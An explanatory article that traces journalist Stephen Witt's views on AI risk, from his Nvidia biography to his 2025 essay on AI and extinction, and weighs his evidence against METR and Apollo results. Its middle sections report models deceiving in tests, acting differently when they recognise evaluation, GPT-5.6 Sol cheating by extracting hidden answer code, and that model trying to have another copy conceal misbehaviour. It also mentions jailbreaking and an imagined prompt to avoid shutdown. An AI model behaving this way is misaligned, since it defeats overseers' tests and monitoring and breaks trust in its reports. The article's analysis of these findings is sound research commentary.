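# Stephen Witt's views on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

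## What did Witt think of AI's dangers when his Nvidia book appeared?

Stephen Witt is an American journalist who writes about technology. His second book, *The Thinking Machine* (2025), is a history of Nvidia, the company whose chips run most modern artificial intelligence, and a biography of Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it ever since. In October 2025, six months after the book came out, Witt published an essay in The New York Times on how AI could wipe out humanity. He had been raising versions of this worry with Huang since 2023, with little success.

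Witt grew up in Minnesota, took a degree at the University of Chicago and worked in finance for some years before he trained as a journalist at Columbia. His first book, *How Music Got Free*, was about the MP3 and music piracy. The New Yorker ran an excerpt, and Penguin Random House, his American publisher, lists it as a finalist for three prizes. He then wrote for the magazine until writer's block stopped him almost completely for about five years.

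Witt came to AI late in his career. As a young intern at Argonne National Laboratory, he applied to the AI group but didn't get in. The laboratory put him on automatic differentiation, a way of having a computer do calculus on a program's own code. It is now part of how nearly every AI system learns, but he gave it up because it seemed so far from AI. He paid the field little attention until he saw ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company*, an episode of the Modern CTO podcast, he recalled thinking that ChatGPT wrote better than he did and that he would never find work again. He took up writing about AI "as a hedge against that". He told much the same story on another podcast, TechStuff, in November 2025. By both accounts, the first danger Witt saw in AI was to his own livelihood. He gave them years after the event, but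 they fit what he wrote in the book.

To get access to Nvidia, Witt told The New Yorker that Huang had agreed to a profile, and told Huang that The New Yorker wanted to run one, when neither was true yet. Huang's staff had set aside one hour, but Witt ended up with six interviews.

Nvidia sells chips that are fast at a particular kind of arithmetic. An ordinary processor works through a program more or less one step at a time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold to people who play video games, breaks a large calculation into many small ones and does them at the same time. Neural networks, which are programs made of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, need this kind of calculation. A network learns from examples, with a small correction to the numbers whenever its answer is off, so nobody writes its rules by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, at the University of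 Toronto, trained a network to recognise images on two gaming cards, and other AI researchers then began using Nvidia's hardware too. The chips now both train networks and produce their answers. Witt explained in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an April 2025 episode of The New Yorker Radio Hour, that a request to ChatGPT travels to a warehouse full of Nvidia equipment and comes back as a term paper or a picture.

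Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. People who fear such a catastrophe from AI usually doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence whose aims differed from ours. Up to the summer of 2025, Witt talked less readily about extinction than about two outcomes that are not existential risks: people losing their trade to a chatbot, and machines doing all the work while people live on with little to do.

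### Breakfast with Huang, 2023

The New Yorker published Witt's profile of Huang at the end of 2023. The two men had met that year for breakfast at a Denny's, the diner chain where Huang washed dishes as a teenager and later worked out the plan for Nvidia. The book's introduction centers on that breakfast, and brief portions of the book first ran in the magazine in different form, according to its copyright page.

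The night before he had breakfast with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, Witt watched a video in which a robot stared at its own hands, as if it recognised them, and then sorted coloured blocks. It gave him chills. "The obsolescence of my species seemed near," he writes. Huang told him that the robot was no different from a microwave oven. Witt objected that a robot acting on its own surely carries risks that a microwave does not, and Huang answered that he had never worried about the technology.

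Witt described the danger he saw for himself as obsolescence. The introduction to his Nvidia book also discusses extinction, but as something other people fear. He reports that many technologists see a direct threat to the survival of the species, among them the Toronto scientists who first got neural networks running on Huang's chips. He also writes that hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement in May 2023 that, in his summary, equated the risk of runaway AI with that of nuclear war. The statement itself was slightly more modest, asking governments and companies to treat extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Towards the end of a meal with Huang, Witt said he expected to feed his interview notes into a machine some day soon and watch it produce better prose than his own. Huang told him he had a few years and that fiction writers would be replaced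 first.

By the time of the profile, Witt was already uneasy about AI's dangers and in the habit of pressing Huang on them. He did not yet claim, in his own voice, that AI might kill everyone. His only comment in the introduction about the long run is that the implications for the human species "cannot be known".

Witt did not always voice this unease. In March 2024 he went to Nvidia's yearly conference in San Jose and described it to Ari Shapiro of NPR, in an interview available as WKMS's *How Nvidia dominated the AI chip market* (2024). Witt was delighted throughout. He said the conference felt like a visit ten years into the future. He had tried software of the kind Nvidia was building, which makes a three-dimensional scene from a spoken command, and it reminded him of the opening of Genesis. Shapiro asked about GPUs, Nvidia's lead over Intel, whether federal subsidies would bring chip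 factories back to the United States, and what Huang was betting on next. He did not ask about danger, and Witt did not bring it up. Because this was a short news item about Nvidia's share price, the omission is weak evidence that Witt had changed his mind, but the interview does show that his enthusiasm was real and that he held it along with his dread.

### The Fear

The book's last chapters are darker than its first. In them, Witt calls dread about where AI is leading "the Fear" and admits to feeling it himself. *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage where he explains that it seemed to him that his profession, then reality, then consciousness were coming to an end.

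The first of these is the old worry from 2022. The second probably concerns synthetic images and voices. Witt told David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker and host of its radio programme, that Huang expected nearly everything on a screen to pass through some AI filter within about five years. A year earlier, Witt had described a computer-made ramen shop to NPR, with light on the counters and steam rising from the pot, as "indistinguishable" from a real one. He called that software fantastic. If this reading is right, he had come to see much the same power as a reason for grief when he wrote the book.

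"The end of consciousness" is the strangest and most serious of the three. Taken literally, it would be an existential catastrophe, worse than unemployment or fakery, because a world without conscious beings would have no people in it, even if machines kept working. But Witt presents all three as how things seemed to him. He is describing a mood, and the passage doesn't show how likely he thought any of them was or how soon they might happen.

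Reviewers disagree about when the Fear took hold of Witt. In a review that the South African site Stuff republished from The Conversation, an academic at the University of Canberra treats it as one of Witt's reasons for writing the book, and finds him still afraid at the end despite Huang's assurances. PrometheusRoot's *Thinking Machine*, an unsigned review that gives the fullest account of the closing chapters, says the Fear began in the final section. The two accounts can both be right, since Witt went to Nvidia because he feared for his job and then, during the reporting, spent time with the work of people who thought AI endangered everyone.

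Witt describes the Fear as shared by arguably the three most cited computer scientists alive. He writes at length about Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto students had trained that first network on gaming cards, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. Both became alarmed in early 2023. Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent, while Huang's estimate of the danger was in effect zero. Hinton complained that for every very smart person working out how to stop AI from taking over, ninety-nine were working to make it better.

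Witt does not settle the matter between them, and PrometheusRoot's reviewer criticises him for it, complaining that his own feelings crowd out the argument and that the book presents the sceptics poorly. Yann LeCun, the best known of them, gets much less space than Bengio and Hinton, and the view that present systems are elaborate statistical tools appears mainly as the opinion of a busy man with money at stake. An unsigned review is weak authority, but the criticism is specific and the quoted passages support it. In the spring of 2025, Witt had the testimony of distinguished scientists and his own reaction to the tools to go on. None of these reviewers reports that he explained how an AI would do the harm or endorsed a probability of it.

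Witt told Remnick on the radio that he had tried using ChatGPT for the book because he did not want to be a Luddite. This casts doubt on the same review's report that he confessed to being too afraid to use it, though perhaps he was afraid and tried anyway. He gave the program five or six of his own paragraphs and asked for the next one, but the result read like an encyclopaedia article. This is the one place where Witt tested his first fear, and the program failed at the part of the job he cared about. It was better at explaining technical ideas. He repeatedly asked it to explain things such as a chip's clock cycle as if to a twelve-year-old, and the answers were so good that he could hardly improve on them, though he did not copy them out.

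The book also describes a more ordinary danger, AI's use of electricity. Witt reports that an AI search takes about ten times the power of a conventional one and that the largest data centres draw more power than a nuclear reactor produces. He worries about the effects on the climate and the electricity supply, but this concern is separate from the Fear.

### The Clarke clip

Witt brought a 1964 film clip to his last interview with Huang. In it, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke cheerfully predicts that machines will one day outthink the people who made them and that mechanical evolution will take over from biological evolution. Huang lost his temper. He shouted that he had never read Clarke's books, with an expletive before "books", and asked why he was giving up his time for this. Witt described what was presumably the same outburst on the technology podcast Intelligent Machines,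 saying that it went on for twenty minutes and that Nvidia's press staff were too frightened to step in. The podcast account comes from TWiT's *Inside Jensen Huang's NVIDIA Empire*, a summary that software wrote and a person edited, so its wording may not be exact.

Witt has told the story often. His account of the year, the clip, the shouting and the books Huang had not read hardly changes, but the reason he gives for showing the clip does.

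On the radio in April 2025, Witt described the clip as a way to put pressure on Huang. After Remnick raised Hinton's warnings, Witt replied that he had asked Huang about them in every interview, because he thought the question so important, and that Huang had brushed him off each time. "I wanted to push him a little," he said, so he found the Clarke film. On TechStuff in November, he described it as a way to draw out Huang's imagination. In the Modern CTO interview, which seems to be later still (the host mentions Huang's December 2025 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast), Witt said that he "wasn't even trying to provoke him".

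Pushing Huang a little and not trying to provoke him are not quite contradictory, since reporters often push people and are surprised by the reaction. The clip also fits either motive, because Clarke predicts that machines will succeed us but isn't upset about it. Still, the April version is probably the best evidence of Witt's motive. It is the earliest of the three and the only one from the week the book came out. It also agrees with the LessWrong reviewer's impression that Witt annoyed Huang by pushing hard on risk. However, Remnick had set the subject, which made it natural for Witt to connect the story with danger.

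The late version best explains what Witt was asking. When Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, asked what the yelling had been about, Witt said he had kept asking Huang, in different forms, what the world will look like in twenty years, when robots do the manual work and AI does the thinking, and whether people will have a place in it. He added that the question stands even for someone who sees no existential risk and expects a utopia: "Are we just going to play tennis?" This worry about purpose is close to the one from the 2023 breakfast, and Huang could have agreed with Witt entirely on safety and still had no answer to it.

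Witt's explanation of Huang's anger also shifts. He told Remnick that he did not think Huang could help himself. In the book, according to PrometheusRoot, he treats the outburst as a strategic performance meant to close the subject. He told Beasley that Huang hates to speculate and hates to have his time wasted. Only the strategic explanation makes the shouting a response to the topic of risk itself, and it is unclear which explanation Witt believes.

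### On the air in 2025

Witt made his starkest statement of that spring in his interview with Remnick. They were discussing dishwashing and household robots, which Huang expects to be a huge market, when Remnick asked what other jobs would go. "All of them," Witt said. He could not imagine what people would do instead, except perhaps live theatre.

Witt was partly joking. When Remnick asked whether this meant the elimination of labour rather than just its relief, Witt answered "almost all forms of labor", but by then he was describing Huang's outlook as much as his own. He gave no date. The five to ten years he had mentioned earlier was his guess at Huang's timetable for robots. But he was himself baffled about what people would do, and he says he put that question to Huang. He was calmer about his own profession. Asked what would become of people who write books, he imagined a work of non-fiction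 becoming something like a database, which an AI would rewrite on the spot for a chip engineer or a student. When Remnick said this was freaking him out, Witt laughed and said it could happen.

Witt contrasted Hinton, the godfather of the software, who left Google to warn the public and thinks "we are in big trouble", with Huang, the godfather of the hardware, who thinks Hinton is being ridiculous. "Jensen's winning," Witt added. Remnick asked whether Huang had convinced him. In the transcript, Witt replies "Yes", then immediately says that Huang started screaming at him when he raised these points.

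Witt's "yes" is very unlikely to mean that Huang had won him over, although it reads that way out of context. The next sentence doesn't explain how he came to be convinced, and a transcriber can easily turn the "yeah" with which people start an answer into a "yes". Given what follows, it may also have been a joke. Witt's book had just come out, with the Fear in its closing pages, and in the same exchange he told Remnick how important he thought the question was and how dismissive Huang had been. If he had changed sides, he would surely have mentioned it. But Witt had not simply adopted Hinton's position either. He reported the warning as Hinton's, not as his own. "Jensen's winning" seems to mean that events were going Huang's way, not that Huang was right.

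Witt said much less about danger in his other interviews that spring and summer. On 11 April, three days after publication, he recorded a conversation with The Motley Fool, a company that sells investment advice. He spoke as a business analyst and called AI a civilisational advance. Quartz reported that he talked to CNBC about Huang's character and said that Huang was fuelled by anxiety. Andrew Keen, who interviewed him for the podcast Keen On America, did mention control over increasingly powerful AI systems in his show notes, but he listed it as a threat to Nvidia's position, alongside Chinese competitors and tariffs. That is an odd place for it, because losing control of AI would do harm far beyond Nvidia's market share.

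In *Intelligent with Two G's*, an episode of TWiT's Intelligent Machines, the hosts asked Witt about gaming, chip prices, profit margins and what keeps rivals out. The summary of his part has nothing about whether superintelligence would be safe, although the episode's news list included an item on a new laboratory set up to pursue it.

Witt had a book to sell, so he talked to investors about Nvidia's prospects and to hardware podcasters about hardware, as they wanted. His silences about AI risk shouldn't be read as second thoughts. Beasley later asked him a more open question, which of Huang's answers was his favourite. Witt picked the time Huang screamed at him, and said he had constantly tried to get Huang to talk about AI risk.

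## Why did Witt write in October 2025 that AI could wipe out humanity?

Witt's essay "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World" appeared in The New York Times on 10 October 2025. It opens with two founders of modern AI who disagree about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio had told Witt in 2024 that he slept badly when he thought about the future, because he feared that an AI would design a "super-coronavirus" to kill everyone. He said nothing else came "close in terms of the scale of danger". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected a new era of prosperity and thought talk of extinction was ridiculous.

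Witt already knew this disagreement well and had left it unresolved in the Nvidia book. In the essay he tries to resolve it with data. He complains that the debate has been stuck in theory for a decade, and turns instead to evaluators, the people and organisations who test what AI models can do and how they behave. He writes that he hoped their findings would make his fears look ridiculous. They made him more worried, and he gives this as the reason for his conclusion.

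### The evidence he collected

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a chatbot that refuses may still be able to do what was asked. Witt reports that testers keep finding ways to get answers anyway, a practice called jailbreaking.

His figures on lying come from Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deception in AI models. In one of its tests, models deceived in 1 to 5 percent of runs. When the testers told OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, that it had a single goal, the rate rose above 20 percent. A prerelease version reached almost 30 percent.

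Witt also describes models that behave well when they seem to recognise a test. He calls this "sycophancy", but AI researchers normally use that word for flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes, and call what he describes "evaluation awareness". The slip matters a little because someone can check a flattering answer, whereas a model that recognises tests makes the test results doubtful, so Apollo's 1 to 5 percent could be too low.

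Witt relies on METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, for evidence of how fast AI is progressing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

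A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster, so the figure isn't how long it can work alone, as people often assume. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score.

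### Following the trend into 2026

Witt reports that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and lately about every four. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. A 40-hour working week is about twenty times as long, so reaching it would take about 4.3 doublings, or about 30 months at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. Counting from August 2025, models would reach week-long tasks in early 2028 or January 2027, respectively.

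They seem to have got there slightly sooner than even the faster rate implied. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on a report in The Information, put the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and its doubling time at 3.6 months.

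The early arrival is partly due to a higher starting point. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. A 40-hour week is about 3.5 doublings from 214 minutes, or 14 months at four months each, which gives October 2026 when counted from GPT-5's release. On the enlarged set, the doubling time was still about seven months for the period since 2019, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. So the faster of Witt's two rates was the better guide, and anyone who dismissed it as a blip in 2025 was wrong.

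The measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by March, but with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

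The problem was worst in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not endorse any of these numbers. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

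The November measurements use a new set of tasks, many of them much longer. METR also tested the models on work that needs judgement, and they did poorly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with its own office work. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

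In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) goes further and argues that people who extrapolate METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares such extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Others inferred the extrapolated horizons from a different index of ability, so the gap isn't an error in METR's own measurements. But it is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon on the chart can be left to work alone for a week.

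The trend therefore strongly supports Witt on speed, but only for work with a checkable answer. Planning the end of humanity against people who would try to prevent it has no automatic scoring and allows no second attempt, so it is probably closer to the work that models still do badly. It is unclear how long they will keep doing badly at it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the month of Witt's essay, as they had before, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

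### From lying in a test to the fatal prompt

The prompt in Witt's title is imaginary. He pictures someone reckless, within a few years, telling a leading AI that its only goal is to avoid being turned off. Apollo's deception rates come from other tests. The test closest to Witt's scenario gave GPT-5 a single goal, and its result suggests that giving a model a single goal makes it more likely to deceive. It doesn't show that a model would go from deceiving people to killing them, or that it could. The rates are also shares of runs in situations that researchers designed to bring out deception, so they can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot lies in ordinary use, let alone the chance of extinction.

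Evidence from 2026 makes Witt's general worry about deception look better founded than it did when he wrote. Besides the cheating, METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about being in a test. OpenAI had also shared its own reports, in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch misbehaviour this crude, it would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Witt treats a high rate of deception as a danger sign, but by METR's reasoning a low rate might be one too, so it is hard to say what test result should have calmed him.

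He ends by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Physicists understood soon after the discovery of fission that a bomb was possible, and he thinks AI has now reached the same point. He concludes that an AI could wipe out humanity if it had a pathogen laboratory, the wrong safety guidelines and enough intelligence.

This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it says only that extinction is possible, not how likely it is. Almost all the difficulty is in knowing how much intelligence is "enough". An AI that was intelligent enough to kill everyone, and had the means and no restraint, could of course do it. Physicists in 1939 could measure the energy that a splitting nucleus released and start calculating how much uranium a bomb would need. Nobody has a comparable figure for the intelligence needed to cause extinction, and we can't get one from an AI's time horizon on software tasks.

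LeCun could therefore accept Witt's last sentence about what an AI could do and still disagree with Bengio. LeCun has long argued that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence and that engineers can build safe objectives into whatever replaces them. The progress of 2026 is strong evidence against his low estimate of language models. Jailbreaks and deception tests show that companies have not yet built safe objectives reliably, but Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether anyone can, and Witt's evidence doesn't settle that.

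Still, the conditional is useful because readers can see from it what to watch. Jailbreaking is relevant to the safety guidelines, and METR's work is relevant to the intelligence. Witt offers much less on the laboratory, the physical part of his scenario.

### The pathogen

Witt's two main facts about biology are that OpenAI had rated GPT-5's biological risk as high and that scientists at Stanford had used AI to design a virus. Neither is quite as alarming as it first looks. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for the rating. The Stanford virus attacks bacteria, and its designers used a model trained on genomes rather than a chatbot. Their work does show that AI can produce a working viral genome not found in nature, which many people would have doubted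 a few years earlier. Making something that spreads among humans and kills them is much harder, and nobody in Witt's essay has done it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial was running while OpenAI prepared GPT-5 for release. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half of them could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

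Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave modest help at most, and they are now well out of date.

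The trial is evidence against one version of the danger, in which a chatbot enables an amateur to make a bioweapon. It is much weaker evidence against Witt's scenario, in which the AI already has a laboratory. A novice fails at pipetting and at keeping cells alive, but skilled staff or good robots would not. Witt's scenario requires an AI that can design the pathogen and people or machines that will make it, and the trial didn't examine either.

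OpenAI has continued to rate its models' biological risk as high since Witt wrote. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High for biological and chemical risk. Companies use such ratings to decide how carefully to guard a model, and may apply them before they are sure the model is dangerous. So the rating is evidence of serious concern among people who have tested the models, but it doesn't show that any of them could design Bengio's pathogen. Anthropic's safety policy treats help with novel chemical and biological weapons as more serious than help with known ones, and a super-coronavirus would count as novel.

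### Remedies and replies

Witt doesn't think blocking the fatal prompt would work, because somebody would find a way around it. He relays Bengio's alternative of building a powerful, completely honest AI that puts safety above everything else, and having other AI agents answer to it. Bengio would need a way to confirm that this AI was honest, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests how hard that is. He would also need every developer to use it, including the reckless one in Witt's scenario.

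Witt also spoke to Chris Painter, METR's policy director. An organisation like METR can itself help by providing outside scrutiny, and its 2026 reports include some practical advice. METR praised OpenAI for monitoring the use of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company and for not training the model on its written reasoning, because such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions there. It added that a test shortly before release can't show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to find that out.

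The essay is nearly silent about Nvidia's part in all this, although Witt had spent years writing about the company.

The Fox News column focused more on the essay's alarm than on its evidence. The columnist called the headline "pretty frightening" and paired the essay with a Washington Post article on whether AI will destroy us. He granted that Witt had included LeCun for balance but guessed that readers would remember the man who can't sleep. He is probably right, and this is a fair criticism of how the essay affects readers. He did not discuss Apollo's or METR's figures, where an effective rebuttal would have to start. Naam's article comes closer to such a rebuttal, though it criticizes the forecasters who use METR's chart rather than Witt.

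Witt's plan to settle the argument with evaluators' data also depends on the public being able to see it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it came out. METR says they didn't alter its conclusions, but warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for robust oversight. In the November assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

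## How likely does Witt think catastrophe is, and does he expect superintelligence?

As far as the public record shows, Witt has never put a probability on catastrophe. His essay describes what would make extinction possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In March 2026 the economist Russ Roberts, who hosts EconTalk (2026), asked him about the risks of AI to humanity. Witt answered at length but gave no figure, and he gave none to Modern CTO either. He also doesn't seem to have given a date for superintelligence or said outright that he expects it.

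Many people who work on AI do give numbers. In September 2026, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10 or 20 percent for an AI catastrophe, and sometimes far higher.

These odds are guesses, and the people who offer them don't always mean the same thing by catastrophe or have the same period in mind. A journalist's guess would probably be worth less than most. Still, without one from Witt, it is hard to know how worried he wants his readers to be. Someone who gave extinction a 1 percent chance and someone who gave it 50 percent could both accept the essay's conclusion, but the first might ask for better testing while the second might want the whole industry to stop.

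It would be a mistake to guess Witt's probability of catastrophe from his tone, which depends on the occasion. Three weeks after the essay, he discussed it on Offline, a podcast hosted by Jon Favreau. In the notes to *Is AI Too Big to Fail or Too Dangerous to Succeed?* (2025), Crooked Media calls the essay a "dire warning" but says both men have more hope for the future of AI "than you would expect". Producers write such notes to attract listeners, so they are weak evidence of Witt's views. Still, someone who had read only the essay would surely have guessed a higher probability than someone who had read only the notes.

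### His forecasts of ordinary progress

In December 2025 *The Thinking Machine* won the Financial Times and Schroders award for business book of the year, and more interviews followed. The published descriptions of three of them include no estimate of the risk from Witt. The notes to London Futurists' *Jensen Huang and the zero billion dollar market, with Stephen Witt* (2025) cover *The Thinking Machine* and Nvidia, although one of the hosts has written a book on superintelligence. The description of the Machines Like Us podcast episode *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) mentions superintelligence, but it gives Huang's opinion, that developing it carries no risk, and not Witt's. In January, in *Jensen Huang re-engineered Nvidia to make it the most valuable company*, D'Alton and Witt (2026) discussed how AI is changing society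 and whether investment in it could create a bubble.

Witt has been more willing to predict ordinary progress. In *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, a Fortune interview (Lichtenberg, 2025), he said of AI, "This stuff is real." He expected that in ten years people would use AI as often as they use the internet or electricity, and that there would be a "spreading wave of robots and autonomy". He thought a financial crash was possible if companies don't recoup their spending on data centres in time, and that one might already be under way. But he treated that as separate from whether the technology works.

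None of this implies that Witt expects superintelligence. A forecast of how often people will use AI could come true even if AI systems get no smarter than they were in 2025, just as electricity is used everywhere without being intelligent. The forecast is also consistent with the essay, since people could come to depend on AI in daily life and still be in danger from it.

How intelligent AI systems become depends partly on computing power, and two of Witt's remarks about its effect are in tension. On TechStuff, in November 2025, he said that the gains from adding chips would presumably level off eventually. In March he told Roberts that AI is "basically linear", meaning that more computing power makes the computer smarter, and that demand for it is practically unlimited because nobody is ever satisfied with the intelligence they have.

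"Linear" is wrong if he meant it strictly. Researchers find that a language model's error in predicting text falls by roughly the same percentage each time they multiply the computing power used in training by ten. If the first improvement takes ten units of computing power, the second takes a hundred and the third a thousand. Progress can stay steady for years, but only if developers keep multiplying the computing power they use.

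Witt made that remark while explaining to Roberts why AI had made Nvidia so rich, and he was probably not forecasting anything. His explanation only required that more chips had kept producing better AI so far. The TechStuff remark is about the future, so it is the better guide to his expectations, although "presumably" suggests an assumption more than a considered view. Witt also doesn't say how capable AI would be when the gains level off. Adding chips will by itself produce superintelligence if that level is far above the best human experts, but not if it is below them. Developers can also improve AI without more chips, and Witt himself credits much of the boom to the transformer, a network design Google introduced in 2017 that turns huge amounts of text into a capable model.

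Witt has a reason to distrust people who declare that a technology has reached its limit. He told Modern CTO that in the mid-2000s he was shocked to find a friend who hoped to play backgammon professionally practising with a neural network. He had learned as a student that neural networks were dead. He now thinks the case against them had no factual basis, and he blames Marvin Minsky, the MIT professor who, by his account, bullied researchers out of the field for decades. That is too harsh, since Minsky had helped to prove real limits on the simplest networks. The mistake was to dismiss larger networks too. Witt thinks the field's real problem was a lack of computing power.

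Witt has come closest to giving a date for very powerful AI in a question he kept asking Huang, about what life would be like in twenty years, when machines would do all the work. A machine that could do every mental job would be at least close to superintelligence. But Witt used this premise to get Huang to speculate, and didn't say he expected it to come true within twenty years.

In *The Company Behind the A.I. Boom*, which The New Yorker Radio Hour aired on 26 December 2025, Witt says that robots and AI will eliminate all jobs. The episode repeated his April conversation with David Remnick, so it isn't evidence that he had become more certain over the year. Witt also predicts that robots able to wash dishes without breaking them will probably be available within two or three years of that conversation, which means by the spring of 2028. The transcript of the repeat also clarifies a passage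 in the original, where Witt had seemed to tell Remnick "Yes", Huang had convinced him. The later version reads "Yeah, so when I brought these points up to him", and the sentence goes on to describe the screaming.

### A tool or an organism

Witt gave his fullest answer about the long run at the end of the EconTalk interview. Roberts said that many of his friends in economics see AI as a tool like any other. People had feared that the printing press, the steam engine and electricity would ruin the world or take all the jobs, he said, but it had always turned out well. He thought AI probably would too, though he had other worries about it, and asked Witt for his view.

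Witt said there were two ways to think about AI. In economic terms it looks fantastic, one more tool people can use to raise productivity, cure disease and improve their lives, "full stop". In biology, though, a new kind of creature can emerge, destroy what was there before and rebuild the world to suit itself. He gave four examples. Algae filled the air with oxygen about two billion years ago and killed almost everything then alive. Big cats crossed the land bridge from Asia and did much the same to the animals of North America. Humans wiped out several kinds of large animal when they arrived. The human brain has also changed the planet so much that farm animals now outnumber wild ones by a hundred to one.

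Witt said that a person's expectations of the future depend on whether they see the neural network as a productive tool or as "the next phase of biology". Huang sees it as a tool, because he thinks a machine can imitate biology without being alive. Some of the other pioneers Witt had talked to see something closer to a biological revolution, which can be very dangerous for anyone on the wrong side of it. Witt thinks the outcome will depend on whether these systems can evolve into self-perpetuating organisms with "their own will and their own desire to survive".

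He didn't choose between the two. He spent far longer on biology, and his examples are frightening, but an economist needs less explanation of the economic story, so the difference in length doesn't show which he thinks is more likely. His answer also doesn't settle whether he expects superintelligence, since algae remade the planet without any intelligence, and an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still be a tool.

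Some of the biology is shaky. Livestock outweigh wild mammals by about ten to one, or thirty to one excluding whales and other sea mammals, but wild animals, including insects, vastly outnumber farmed ones. The cats probably helped to drive out some native predators, but far from most of the continent's animals. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, once known as blue-green algae, and scientists have to infer the mass death that followed because microbes of that age left few fossils. The human example is the strongest. Many large animals did disappear after people reached Australia and the Americas, though scientists still argue over how much of this the climate caused.

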